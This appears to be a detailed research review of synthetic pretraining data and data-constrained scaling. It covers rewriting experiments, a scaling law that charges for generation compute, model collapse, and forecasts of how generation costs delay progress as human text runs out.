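Synthetic tokens were worth little on average. An original document averaged 1,243 tokens and a rewrite 708, so 32 rewrites were about 18 times as long as the original. Together they were worth 0.48 times the human text, so each rewritten token was worth about 2.6% of a human one. The inserted explanations were shorter and worth more per token, at about 7%. Even so, a gain of 1.80 times would delay running out of data by about nine months. This gain comes on top of the gain from repetition, so it avoids the double counting that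 affects many multipliers.

The 8-billion-parameter generator was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, and some of its knowledge may have passed into the rewrites. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the gains, because a target model five times larger, and thus closer to the generator in ability, improved more. They didn't have the compute to train a capable generator from the same documents.

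Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, generated synthetic text without an outside model. Most web pages resemble other pages on the same subject, but ordinary pretraining mainly teaches a model how tokens relate within one document. Their method first trains a model to write a document given a related one, then uses that model to write new documents from the whole collection, and finally trains on the old and new text together. The model tends to take the core idea of a page and write a different text around it, which goes beyond paraphrase.

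They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter model on up to a trillion tokens, a much larger scale than in the megadocument experiments. With equal training compute, it beat a strong repetition baseline and achieved what the abstract calls a "significant fraction" of the improvement from 20 times more unique text. In a later thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) stresses that the method doesn't draw on any existing chat model. That makes the result some of the better evidence for frontier developers, who have no stronger model to learn from.

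SynPro, the method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, adapts the synthetic data to what the target model has failed to learn. The target trains until it stops improving. Reinforcement learning then rewards the generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source document and producing text that would help the target at that point. The generator writes a new batch, the target resumes training, and the cycle repeats, typically three times.

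The researchers gave models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule calls for. SynPro yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as much effective data as repeating the text. At the two larger sizes, it also beat training on the same amount of unique human text.

That last result calls for caution about the word "effective", because the study measured accuracy on nine benchmarks instead of loss on web text. One of SynPro's rewards also steers the generator toward text that resembles FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Such text may prepare a model for benchmark questions better than web pages do, without giving it the breadth that more web pages would. The generator also started as an existing chat model, so it could add knowledge of its own, although the faithfulness reward discourages this.

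The table puts these gains side by side. Each multiplier depends on its baseline, so a larger number doesn't always mean a better method.

| Method | Target model | Human text | Data efficiency | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million tokens | 2.09 times | Repetition, ordinary settings |
| The same, with five models | 1.4 billion each | 200 million | 3.75 times | Repetition, ordinary settings |
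| 32 shuffled rewrites | 300 million | 200 million | 1.48 times | Repetition, strong weight decay |
| 32 stitched rewrites | 300 million | 200 million | 1.64 times | Repetition, strong weight decay |
| 32 inserted explanations | 300 million | 200 million | 1.80 times | Repetition, strong weight decay |
| SynPro | 400 million | 800 million | 5.2 times | Plain repetition, scored on benchmarks |

### Whether a model can add information its data lacked

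There is a simple argument that none of this should work. A generator learns about the world only from its training text, so whatever it writes can't contain anything about the world that the text did not. Information theory has a precise version, called the data processing inequality. If W is the world, X is the human text and S is synthetic text made from X alone, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; X)

where I(W; X) is the amount of information that X carries about W. It also follows that someone who has X learns nothing more about W from reading S as well.

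The inequality is a theorem, so anyone disputing its conclusion has to show that its conditions don't hold. One condition is that S depends only on X. Checking samples violates it, because the result of running generated code or testing a generated design in a laboratory depends on something other than the training text. Keeping only the samples that pass a test adds log₂(1/p) bits per kept sample, where p is the acceptance rate. A test that one sample in ten passes adds 3.3 bits, and a test that one in a thousand passes adds 10. An ordinary token carries about 2.9 bits at a loss of 2 nats, so a passed test adds only as much information as a few tokens of text, but that information bears directly on whether the answer is right.

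An outside generator, like the one in the megadocument study, also breaks the condition because it adds information it learned from other text. This helps a developer with access to a stronger model, but it doesn't increase the total human knowledge available to all developers.

The other reply is that the inequality ignores limits on compute. It compares what an ideal reader with unlimited time could work out from X and from S. Real models extract much less than that from their training text, and synthetic data can help them extract more, just as proofs help a student even though a math textbook's axioms already imply all its theorems.

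The cleanest evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, had it generate text with no prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on the original and generated text together. This added no outside information, yet the loss fell from 3.57 to about 3.43, as low as their estimate for an infinitely large single model. They cite a theory that the new model in effect combines the first model with one trained from scratch, and so gets some of the benefit of an ensemble. That would also explain why they found in 2026 that adding this kind of data to a large ensemble brought no further gain. Rewrites and megadocuments did improve the ensembles, so they must help in some other way.

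Putting the original text after its rewrites in a megadocument worked better than putting it before them. A rewrite usually has less detail than its source, so predicting the source from the rewrite is harder than the reverse, and Kim and colleagues suspect that a model learns more general patterns from the harder task. They connect this with epiplexity, a proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited compute can find in data. Ordinary information theory, by contrast, treats both orders as equivalent.

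The inequality does limit synthetic data, but current models haven't reached that limit, and how far away it is depends on the kind of knowledge. More compute can bring out connections, methods and the consequences of known facts, but it can't supply the result of an experiment that no one has run or the population of a village that no document mentions. Forecasts that use one multiplier for all text probably understate what synthetic data can do for reasoning and overstate what it can do for factual knowledge.

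### Model collapse as a discount in a forecast

Villalobos and colleagues warned that training models on model output round after round reduces variety, a problem called model collapse. Rare words, facts and styles disappear first, because a model produces them less often than people do, and the next model is trained on even fewer. Whether this matters for a forecast depends mostly on whether synthetic text replaces human text or is added to it.

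Suppose a model estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 measured people. It then generates 1,000 heights around that estimate, with the correct spread, and the next model learns from those.

If each model sees only the latest batch, every round adds a new error of the same typical size. The expected squared error of the tenth model is ten times that of the first, and it keeps growing. If each model instead averages all the heights so far, including the original measurements, the new error in round k counts only 1/k² as much. The total is then

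1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the original error, which comes to 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.64. Accumulating the data prevents collapse, although the first model is still the best. That is the data processing inequality at work, since taking an average already extracts everything that the measurements reveal about the mean. Language models leave more in their data unused, which is why synthetic text can improve them.

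Experiments with language models broadly fit this picture. According to Kim and colleagues, the self-trained model of 2025 beat its teacher only because it also trained on the human text. Some theorists had gone further, arguing that even a little synthetic data does harm. Kang and colleagues describe work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data led to collapse in a model with 124 million parameters trained on children's stories. In Kang and colleagues' own much larger experiments, rewritten web pages caused no such damage, but textbooks written from keywords raised the loss in many cases, especially with small datasets, much as the theory predicts. When a model rewrites a web page, the human document keeps its output varied, but a model writing a textbook from a keyword has to rely on its own habitual patterns for the rest.

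Developers' practice is much closer to accumulation. They keep their old web crawls, and the open datasets with known proportions are still mostly human text. Researchers who want to avoid machine-written pages can also go back to older crawls, as Roberts and colleagues did by using only pages archived before 2023. No one has tested many successive rounds of training on synthetic text at scale. Kang and colleagues studied a single round, but a developer that trains each model on text from the previous one goes through a new round with every release.

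The discount can't make deliberately produced synthetic data worth less than zero, because the developer can measure its effect and use less of it. Unlabeled machine-written pages in new web crawls could have negative value, because a developer who needs recent text can't simply leave them out, and they may replace human writing on new subjects instead of adding to it.

Even a large reduction in the estimated value of deliberate synthetic data only slightly changes when human text runs out. Suppose megadocuments give a developer the full multiplier of 1.80, but half of that gain then disappears because the text becomes more uniform with each generation of models. The multiplier falls to 1.4, and human text runs out about four months earlier than with the full gain.

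## A scaling law that charges for generating the data

Most studies of the best mix of human and synthetic text don't count the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Kang and colleagues, who found that about 30% rewritten text worked best, left it out, as did Qin and colleagues in their work on math data. But a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to split it between rewriting and training. In October 2026, Roberts and colleagues, based at Princeton, Stanford and the trading firm Jane Street, published a scaling law that counts both uses. It predicts the best rewrite fraction (the share of training tokens that are model-written restatements of human documents) for a given amount of compute, both when human text is plentiful and when it is scarce.

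### The formula

The law changes one term of the Chinchilla formula and adds another:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R is the rewrite fraction, and T is the number of distinct human tokens available. The first two terms, the penalties for finite model size and finite data, work as before.

E(R) replaces the constant E, the floor below which the loss cannot fall. It depends on the mix because a model trained on a blend of human and rewritten text learns to predict that blend. If the test text looks exactly like the human data, adding rewrites can only raise this floor. If the test text includes material that the human data covers poorly, some rewriting can lower it. The formula for the floor is

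E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The first logarithm gives the loss from removing human text, and the second gives the benefit of adding rewrites. λₙ is the share of the test text that human data covers better, and λₛ is the share that rewrites cover better. ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well the other source covers each share. The curve has a single lowest point, which marks the best mix if generation is free.

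F is the penalty for repeating human text, adapted from the law by Lovelace and colleagues:

F = P × (1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

Here (1 − R)D/T is the number of epochs over the human text. The penalty is zero up to one epoch and grows with each additional epoch. P sets how harmful repetition is, and the factor (1 − R)^s reduces the penalty when rewrites are mixed in.

The developer chooses N, D and R to minimize the loss within a total compute budget of

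6ND + 4NᵣRD

where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The second part, the compute for generation, applies only to the RD tokens that are rewrites.

The law assumes that rewriting changes the loss floor but not how fast the model approaches it as parameters and tokens increase. The experiments support this fairly well. When Roberts and colleagues subtracted the loss of the models trained only on human text, results from compute budgets spanning a 3,333-fold range fell close to a single curve.

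### When human text is plentiful

For the case where data is plentiful, the researchers used FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset filtered for educational value, and the FinePhrase rewrites that SmolLM2-1.7B made from it. They trained models on mixtures of the two, with eleven different fractions of rewrites between 0 and 1, and measured loss in bits per byte on Paloma, a benchmark that averages results over 16 collections of text.

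The estimated best fraction rises from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. In the law, it rises only because rewriting takes a shrinking share of the budget. At the smaller budget, the best target model has about 290 million parameters, and the rewriter is six times larger. Producing and training on a rewritten token therefore takes almost five times as much compute as training on a human one. At the larger budget, it takes 5% more. If generation took no compute, the best fraction would be 33% at every budget.

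The main test was a forecast. Using runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, Roberts and colleagues predicted the loss at 33 times as much compute. They then trained a model with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens, of which about 24 billion were rewrites. The generation overhead was

(4 × 1.71 × 0.321) / (6 × 21.9) ≈ 1.7%

The measured loss was 1.1% below the forecast. The forecast was less precise than this suggests, because at this scale a 1.1% reduction in loss normally takes about one and a half times as much compute, according to the fitted curve. However, the forecasts for three other rewrite fractions were also slightly too high, so the predicted ranking was still correct. The table compares the four models with the rewriter. Lower is better in every column except the last, which covers multiple-choice questions.

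| Model | Paloma loss | Math loss | Code loss | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22B, human text only | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 22B, 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 22B, 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 22B, rewrites only | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, the rewriter | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

The target model trained with 32% rewrites had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, with roughly a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. This shows that a model trained on a rewriter's output can outperform the rewriter, but the comparison favors the target model. It has 13 times as many parameters as the rewriter, and the model trained only on human text already had a lower loss than the rewriter on six sources. The rewriter is also a version of SmolLM2 tuned to follow instructions, which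 made it worse at predicting ordinary text. The target model had a lower loss than the untuned version on only three sources.

#### Where the improvement came from

Rewriting lowered the average loss by 0.078, but the gain was uneven across sources. One collection of computer code accounted for a third of it, and five collections of social media posts accounted for another 43%. Eight collections of ordinary web pages, encyclopedia articles, news and research papers together contributed only 4%. On C4, a standard collection of English web pages, the loss rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.828.

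FineWeb-Edu contains little code, whereas SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of it. The rewrites therefore seem to have helped mostly by supplying kinds of text that the human data lacked. In the fitted formula, about nine tenths of the gain comes from raising the share of rewrites from zero to 10% of the tokens, as one would expect if a small amount of text on a missing subject helps a lot. A developer could probably get much of this benefit by adding human-written code.

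Results on a second dataset support the same conclusion. Roberts and colleagues repeated the experiment at small scale with DCLM, which gives a lower loss than FineWeb-Edu even without rewriting. The best fraction fell to about 8% and the gain to 0.006, a fourteenth of the gain on FineWeb-Edu, even though these runs did not count the compute used for generation.

This also matters for the paper's estimate that a model trained only on FineWeb-Edu would need five times as many tokens to match the best mixture at 10²² FLOP. Because the optimal number of tokens grows roughly as the 0.46 power of compute, a fivefold increase in tokens corresponds to about 32 times as much compute. A different fit to the same experiments gives 12 times as many tokens, with a 95% interval from 6 to 45. Neither token multiplier can safely be applied to the whole stock of human text, because that stock includes code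 and conversation, which are missing from FineWeb-Edu.

The best fraction also depends on what the developer wants the model to do well. It levels off at 77% for the loss on multiple-choice questions and reaches 100% for math and code. But the forecasts for these skills were much less accurate. Models trained at the supposedly best settings had losses 4% above the forecast on multiple-choice questions, 14% above on math and 32% above on code. The 1.1% error applies only to the Paloma average, which the researchers had also used to tune their training settings.

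### When human text is scarce

The experiments with scarce text are more relevant to the data shortage. The target models ranged from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and each had the same 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Each target's rewriter was a model of the same size that had trained on those tokens once.

The researchers expressed each compute budget as a number of epochs, from 3 to 24. A budget of 24 is enough to train on the human text 24 times, or to train on it fewer times and use the rest of the compute for rewrites. Since the rewriter is as large as the target, a rewritten token takes 4N FLOP to produce and 6N to train on, compared with 6N for a human token. The share of all compute that goes into producing rewrites and training on them is therefore

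10R / (6 + 4R) = 5R / (3 + 2R)

For the target with 3 billion parameters, the best of the six tested fractions rose from 0.13 at the smallest budget to 0.71 at the largest. The table shows how this affects text and compute use.

| | Budget of 3 epochs | Budget of 24 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Best tested rewrite fraction | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Passes over the human text | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Rewritten tokens | 1.8 billion | 58 billion |
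| Share of compute for producing and training on rewrites | 20% | 80% |
| Share of compute for producing them | 8% | 32% |

With eight times as much compute, the best strategy put nearly all of the increase into rewrites. It used 32 times as many rewritten tokens but only twice as many passes over the human text.

Under the formula, the reason to rewrite text here is to avoid overfitting, unlike in the plentiful case. For the 3-billion-parameter target, repeating the human text 24 times adds a penalty of about 0.40 to the loss. At a rewrite fraction of 0.71, the penalty is about 0.005. So much rewritten text makes the training data less like the test text, which raises the floor by 0.05, but this increase is small compared with the reduction in the overfitting penalty.

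The measured loss at the largest budget was 1.512 with human text alone and about 1.165 with the best mixture. A developer using only human text would avoid most of that difference by no longer repeating the text once the loss began to rise. The fitted formula puts the best result from human text alone at about 1.23, after three or four epochs. The fit for plentiful text suggests that the same model trained on 120 billion fresh tokens would have reached roughly 1.15. Comparing two separately fitted curves is crude, but it suggests that rewriting removed most of the extra loss caused by the shortage, at least on this benchmark.

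Rewriting helped less with factual knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, the 3-billion-parameter target model did better without rewrites at budgets of up to six epochs. The smallest target model did best with human text alone at all but one budget. On math and code, some rewriting helped at every model size and budget.

#### How closely this resembles a frontier developer

Roberts and colleagues designed these experiments to match the position of a company that has the strongest model and so can only use rewriters it trained earlier with less compute. Target models trained on the rewritten text consistently did better than the rewriter, so a developer can use this method to improve on its own best model.

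The shortage in the experiments was more severe than any developer now faces. The largest target had fewer than two human tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule and hundreds in recent models. A company would also have far better rewriters. Two other models judging the rewrites preferred the 3-billion-parameter rewriter's to SmolLM2's only 39% of the time. A smaller rewriter produced a math problem that multiplies 62 by 5 and gets 252. Training on such text still lowered the loss, but the study did not measure how many false statements the rewrites contained or whether the target learned them.

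The rewriter may not need to be as large as the target. For a target with 1 billion parameters, replacing a rewriter of the same size with a 3-billion-parameter one closed at most 22% of the gap between the 1-billion and 3-billion targets when each mixture was at its best. This fits evidence from Niklaus and colleagues that small rewriters are usually good enough. If a frontier developer can use a much smaller rewriter, generation will take far less than 32% of its compute, although training on the rewrites will still take most of the compute.

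The rewriters had some outside help. A model that has only been pretrained does not follow instructions well, so the researchers fine-tuned each rewriter on 7 million tokens of rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. This is about a seven-hundredth of the human text, too little to convey many facts, but it might convey useful formats. One experiment suggests that the choice of post-training matters. When a rewriter received SmolLM2's post-training instead, the target's loss fell by a further 0.046 on average, and two sources, one of them the collection of code, accounted for 80% of that drop. By comparison, the entire gain from rewriting for the 3-billion-parameter target was only about 0.06.

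The budget also leaves out the compute for training the rewriter. Training a rewriter of the target's size for one pass over the human text would take as much compute as one epoch of the target's training. Including it would add 33% to the smallest budget but only 4% to the largest. The developer would often already have an earlier model to use as the rewriter.

A better baseline could shrink the advantage of rewriting more than this. Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on a small model and do not report retuning them for repeated text. Kim and colleagues used strong weight decay to limit overfitting, and Lovelace and colleagues found that it reduces the penalty for repetition by about 70%. With the same reduction here, the fitted formula implies that human text alone would reach a loss of about 1.18 instead of 1.23. The mixtures would improve too, and the advantage of rewriting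 would shrink by roughly 40%. Rewriting would probably still help, since Kim and colleagues later found that rewrites also beat repetition with strong weight decay, though an outside generator wrote those rewrites.

The law is less reliable at choosing the fraction when text is scarce. When it was fitted to budgets of up to 18 epochs, it predicted that a fraction of 0.47 would be best for the 3-billion-parameter target at 24 epochs, but 0.71 gave the lowest loss. Using 0.47 raised the loss by only 1.1%, but a forecaster who relied on it would underestimate how much compute goes into rewriting. The constant s, which controls how the best fraction grows with the budget, also varies from 1.5 to 8 between model sizes, so the law provides little information about budgets far beyond 24 epochs.

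### The disagreement about large models

Qin and colleagues' scaling law for paraphrased text implies that paraphrasing becomes almost useless for models above 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues present their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this. Both studies generated text with the same model and had three formats in common, so the quality of the rewrites is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

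However, the two studies measured different things. Qin and colleagues tested their models on held-out text from the training corpus. For such text, the formula for E(R) also implies that rewriting cannot lower the floor. The 22-billion-parameter model improved mainly on code and social media, which FineWeb-Edu covers poorly. Human text was also plentiful in that model's training, so its result shows that replacing some human tokens with rewrites can help. Qin and colleagues instead asked how far rewrites can extend a fixed supply of human text.

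Qin and colleagues are also inconsistent about the scope of their claim. In their introduction, they describe paraphrasing as ineffective for models with at least 7 billion parameters or for datasets at least four times the Chinchilla size. In their later discussion, they join these conditions with "and". The 22-billion-parameter model had only 3.5 tokens per parameter, so it does not test the claim under the later wording.

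The results with scarce text do not contradict the rival law either. For a model with 3 billion parameters and fewer than two human tokens per parameter, the constants published by Qin and colleagues imply that paraphrases could add almost four times the original text. Their estimate falls close to zero only when a model is large and has a normal supply of text, and the scarce-text tests of rewriting by Roberts and colleagues did not cover those conditions.

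The 22-billion-parameter model offers weaker evidence that paraphrases keep their value. It trained on about 52 billion human tokens, while the comparison model trained on 76 billion. According to the fitted constants, having less human text should have raised the loss by about 0.012 if the rewrites were worthless, and by about 0.007 if they were worth only as much as Qin and colleagues' formula allows. On three collections of ordinary English web pages, the loss actually rose by 0.001, rose by 0.003 and fell by 0.007. The rewrites therefore seem to have been worth nearly as much as the human text they replaced, but these are tiny differences between single training runs.

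*Recycling the Web* (2025), which introduced REWIRE, also found benefits in larger models. It repeated a limited set of good web pages four times and added rewrites of pages that quality filters had discarded. The improvement on 22 benchmark tasks grew as models increased from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. However, the rewriting model was much larger than the models being trained, and the discarded pages added human information, so the experiment did not test paraphrasing a fixed set of documents.

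Roberts and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for a direct comparison with the rival formula, but the appendix covers a different question. No one appears to have published a reply or a replication by early December 2026. Their largest run used about 1/900 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they tested only four styles of rewriting. Even if their results were replicated, commercial models would still be far outside the tested range.

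A more direct test would limit a 7-billion-parameter model to 140 billion human tokens, the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends. It would compare well-tuned repetition of those tokens with a mixture of repetition and rewrites. Training for the equivalent of four epochs would take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP per run, a little over twice the compute of the 22-billion-parameter model.

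## Whether the cost of generation delays progress or slows it

If every step of progress takes twice as much compute as it did with human text, developers reach each step later but keep progressing at the same speed. If that multiple keeps rising, they slow down, and if generated data stops helping, they approach a limit. The example below illustrates all three cases. It is not a forecast, because it changes only compute and data, not training methods.

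### Human text runs out and nothing replaces it

The example starts with a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size at which Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of text. It uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

For that much compute, the best model under the formula has about 25 trillion parameters and is trained on about 340 trillion tokens. The example treats those tokens as all the effective human data there is. The size penalty is then 0.0106 and the data penalty 0.0101. They add up to a reducible loss of 0.0207, the part of the loss that more parameters and data could remove.

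Compute now grows fourfold a year. If text were unlimited, the best model size and the best dataset size would each roughly double every year, and reducible loss would shrink in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178)

Since 4^(−0.178) is 0.78, reducible loss would fall by 22% a year. The standard errors of α and β, about 0.02 each, make that figure uncertain by about one percentage point either way.

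With a fixed amount of text, all the extra compute has to go into a larger model. The size penalty falls by 38% a year but the data penalty stays at 0.0101, so reducible loss falls by 20% in the first year, 15% in the second, 11% in the third and 8% in the fourth. Because the data penalty remains, reducible loss never gets below 49% of its starting value.

That 49% is the same whenever the text runs out, because the data penalty always makes up α/(α+β) of the reducible loss in a compute-optimal run. With unlimited text, a developer would reach the same level in 2.9 years, using 56 times as much compute. Enlarging the model without limit is therefore equivalent to at most a 56-fold increase in compute under ordinary scaling, somewhat less than the hundredfold that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. A developer would probably stop enlarging the model well before that, because running it for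 customers would be extremely expensive. By the third year it would have about 1,600 trillion parameters, compared with 210 trillion if text were unlimited.

The rates of decline are more reliable than the losses. The constant 1.8172 has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the reducible loss at the start of the example. The starting run also uses about 87,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla did. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that predicted results outside the fitted range better than the Chinchilla formula in most tests, sometimes with errors several times smaller.

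### Three ways synthetic data could change the path

Suppose a developer can generate tokens as good as human text, but reaching any given loss takes k times as much compute. If compute grows g-fold a year, it makes up the difference after

delay = ln k / ln g

years. With fourfold growth, the delay is half a year when k is 2 and 1.7 years when k is 10. The delay stays the same from then on, and reducible loss still falls by 22% a year.

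Growth itself slows if k rises with scale. Suppose k is proportional to C^0.25, so each fourfold increase in compute multiplies k by 1.41. Useful compute, C/k, then grows only 2.8-fold a year (4^0.75), and reducible loss falls by 17% a year. The developer falls another three months behind every year, so after eight years it has made the progress it would otherwise have made in six.

An exponent of 0.25 could arise because the model learns less from each additional synthetic token. In the formula, this exponent means that effective data grows as the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.59, so doubling the effective data would take 3.2 times as many tokens.

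The remaining possibility is that synthetic tokens help for a while and then add nothing. If they first triple the effective data at no cost, the limit returns at 33% of the starting loss instead of 49%, and the developer gains the equivalent of 1.6 years of ordinary progress.

The table shows reducible loss as a percentage of its starting value. Where training a larger model on human text alone would give a lower loss than generating synthetic data, the table uses that lower loss.

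| Year | Unlimited human text | No synthetic data | k = 2 | k = 10 | k rises as C^0.25 | Data triples, then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| 2 | 61 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 61 |
| 3 | 48 | 61 | 54 | 61 | 57 | 50 |
| 4 | 37 | 56 | 42 | 56 | 48 | 44 |
| 6 | 23 | 52 | 26 | 34 | 33 | 37 |
| 8 | 14 | 50 | 16 | 21 | 23 | 34 |

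For the first two years, the results are the same whether synthetic data is expensive or doesn't exist. A forecaster watching loss over that period could not tell a short delay from a permanent limit. For more than five years, free synthetic data that soon stops helping gives better results than synthetic data with a tenfold cost.

### Why expensive tokens favor larger models

When new tokens take more compute, a developer should enlarge the model first. At the start of the example, a FLOP spent on more parameters lowers the loss as much as a FLOP spent on more tokens. If new tokens then take k times as much compute, adding them is worthwhile only after the size penalty has fallen to 1/k of its starting value. For k = 2, this happens when the model is 7.3 times larger, which takes 1.4 years at fourfold annual growth.

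After that, the best model size and number of tokens depend on how the compute needed to generate a token changes with the size of the target model. If the generator grows along with the target, generation remains a constant share of the compute budget, and the best model size and number of tokens both shrink by about the same proportion. If the generator's size is fixed, each token takes the same amount of compute to generate, and the developer gets more out of each token by training a larger model.

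Suppose generating each token takes a fixed amount of compute, equal to the compute needed to train on one token at the model size that would be best if generation took none. The best model is then 55% larger and trains on 61% fewer tokens. It reaches the same loss the developer would have reached with about half the compute if generation took none. Keeping the old ratio of tokens to parameters would be worse, equivalent to having 2.6 times less compute.

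Rewriting can either slow progress or only delay it, depending on the size of the rewriter. If the rewriter is as large as the target model, a rewritten token always takes 1.67 times as much compute as a human one, which slows progress. With a rewriter of fixed size, the extra compute shrinks relative to training compute as the target grows, so the delay shrinks and the developer eventually catches up.

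A developer that responds to expensive tokens by training a larger model will pay part of the cost later, each time a customer uses the model.

### Which possibility fits which kind of data

Rewriting web pages with a small generator takes very little compute. An overhead of 2% would delay progress by about five days. But the rewrites could stop adding value. If the 1.48- to 1.80-fold gains in the experiments by Kim and colleagues were the most that rewriting could achieve, it would postpone the limit by only seven to ten months at fourfold growth.

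The scarce-text experiments by Roberts and colleagues are more encouraging. For their 3-billion-parameter target model, raising the budget from 21 to 24 epochs lowered the best loss from 1.169 to 1.165, so extra compute was still helping. But it helped only when a larger share of the budget went into rewriting. When the rewrite fraction stayed at 0.47, the loss rose from 1.175 to 1.178.

In the same experiments, total compute rose from 1.09 to 1.47 times the compute needed for training alone as the best rewrite fraction increased from 0.13 to 0.71. This multiple seems to rise with scale over that range, but it cannot exceed 1.67 if the rewriter is the same size as the target model, even when all the text is rewritten. Generation alone would then delay progress by at most about four months, although the total delay would be longer if rewritten tokens are worth less than human ones.

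For checked attempts at math and programming problems, the compute per success could stay constant or rise. It stays about constant if developers move to harder problems only as fast as their models improve, because the success rate then barely changes. If progress requires problems that models solve less and less often, the multiple k rises. When generation takes most of the budget, k grows as C^0.25 if the success rate falls from 10% to 2.5% over four years in which compute C grows fourfold annually. Reinforcement learning also trains on failures, so its multiple stays closer to constant.

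Epoch AI estimated that generating original prose better than a model's usual output takes 2.1 times the compute, which implies a delay of about half a year. Later evidence from reasoning models suggested three to seven times the compute, which implies a delay of 0.8 to 1.4 years. Both estimates hold only if longer reasoning keeps improving the text at the same rate. If the improvement levels off, as Epoch AI expects on most tasks, the compute needed will rise with each generation of models.

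Facts that no document records come closest to a true limit on progress, because generating more text cannot supply them, however much developers spend. A forecast for a whole model should therefore combine separate forecasts for different areas, perhaps with a short delay for mathematics and a lasting limit for knowledge of obscure subjects.

### How fast compute is growing

The same multiple leads to a longer delay when compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching the example's starting point would require 100 times as much compute, which would take 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth or 3.3 years at fourfold.

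The next table uses growth rates that Epoch AI reports for different quantities.

| Yearly growth in compute | Where the rate comes from | Yearly fall in reducible loss with unlimited text | Delay if k = 2 | Delay if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Frontier training runs since 2020 | 25% | 0.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 4-fold | OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025 | 22% | 0.5 years | 1.7 years |
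| 3-fold | The world's stock of AI compute in 2025 | 18% | 0.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.49-fold | Chip performance per dollar | 7% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |

The last row shows what would happen if spending on training runs stopped growing and only the chips improved. It is an extreme case, but most of the recent growth has come from spending. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year.

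Developers have also trained for longer, and that source of growth may soon end. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, it finds, waiting for better chips and methods makes more sense than extending a run. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

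Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's only until they use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's threefold, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to the paper, this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

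#### Power, chips and finance

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on training runs, followed by chip production. It estimated that by 2030 there would be enough power for training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP if they were spread across several sites, and enough chips for runs of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Current construction could allow runs near the bottom of those ranges before the end of the decade. Epoch AI reports that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, and that Meta's Hyperion site will have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed for nine months, that many chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Meta could come close to the example's starting point in 2028, but only by using the entire site for one run.

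The delay formula overstates the problem if the limit is the size of a single site, because a developer can generate data elsewhere. But if the limit is the developer's total budget, every FLOP used for generation is unavailable for training or serving customers.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the loans depended on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which profit from the expansion. Lenders accepted some direct risk but charged 8.5% interest on a $4.5 billion portion without a guarantee, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion.

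The Information, a technology news site, argues instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The two positions partly concern different periods. Anthropic's loans show that a leading developer could finance its next expansion, but they are weak evidence of whether lenders would support several more years of fourfold growth.

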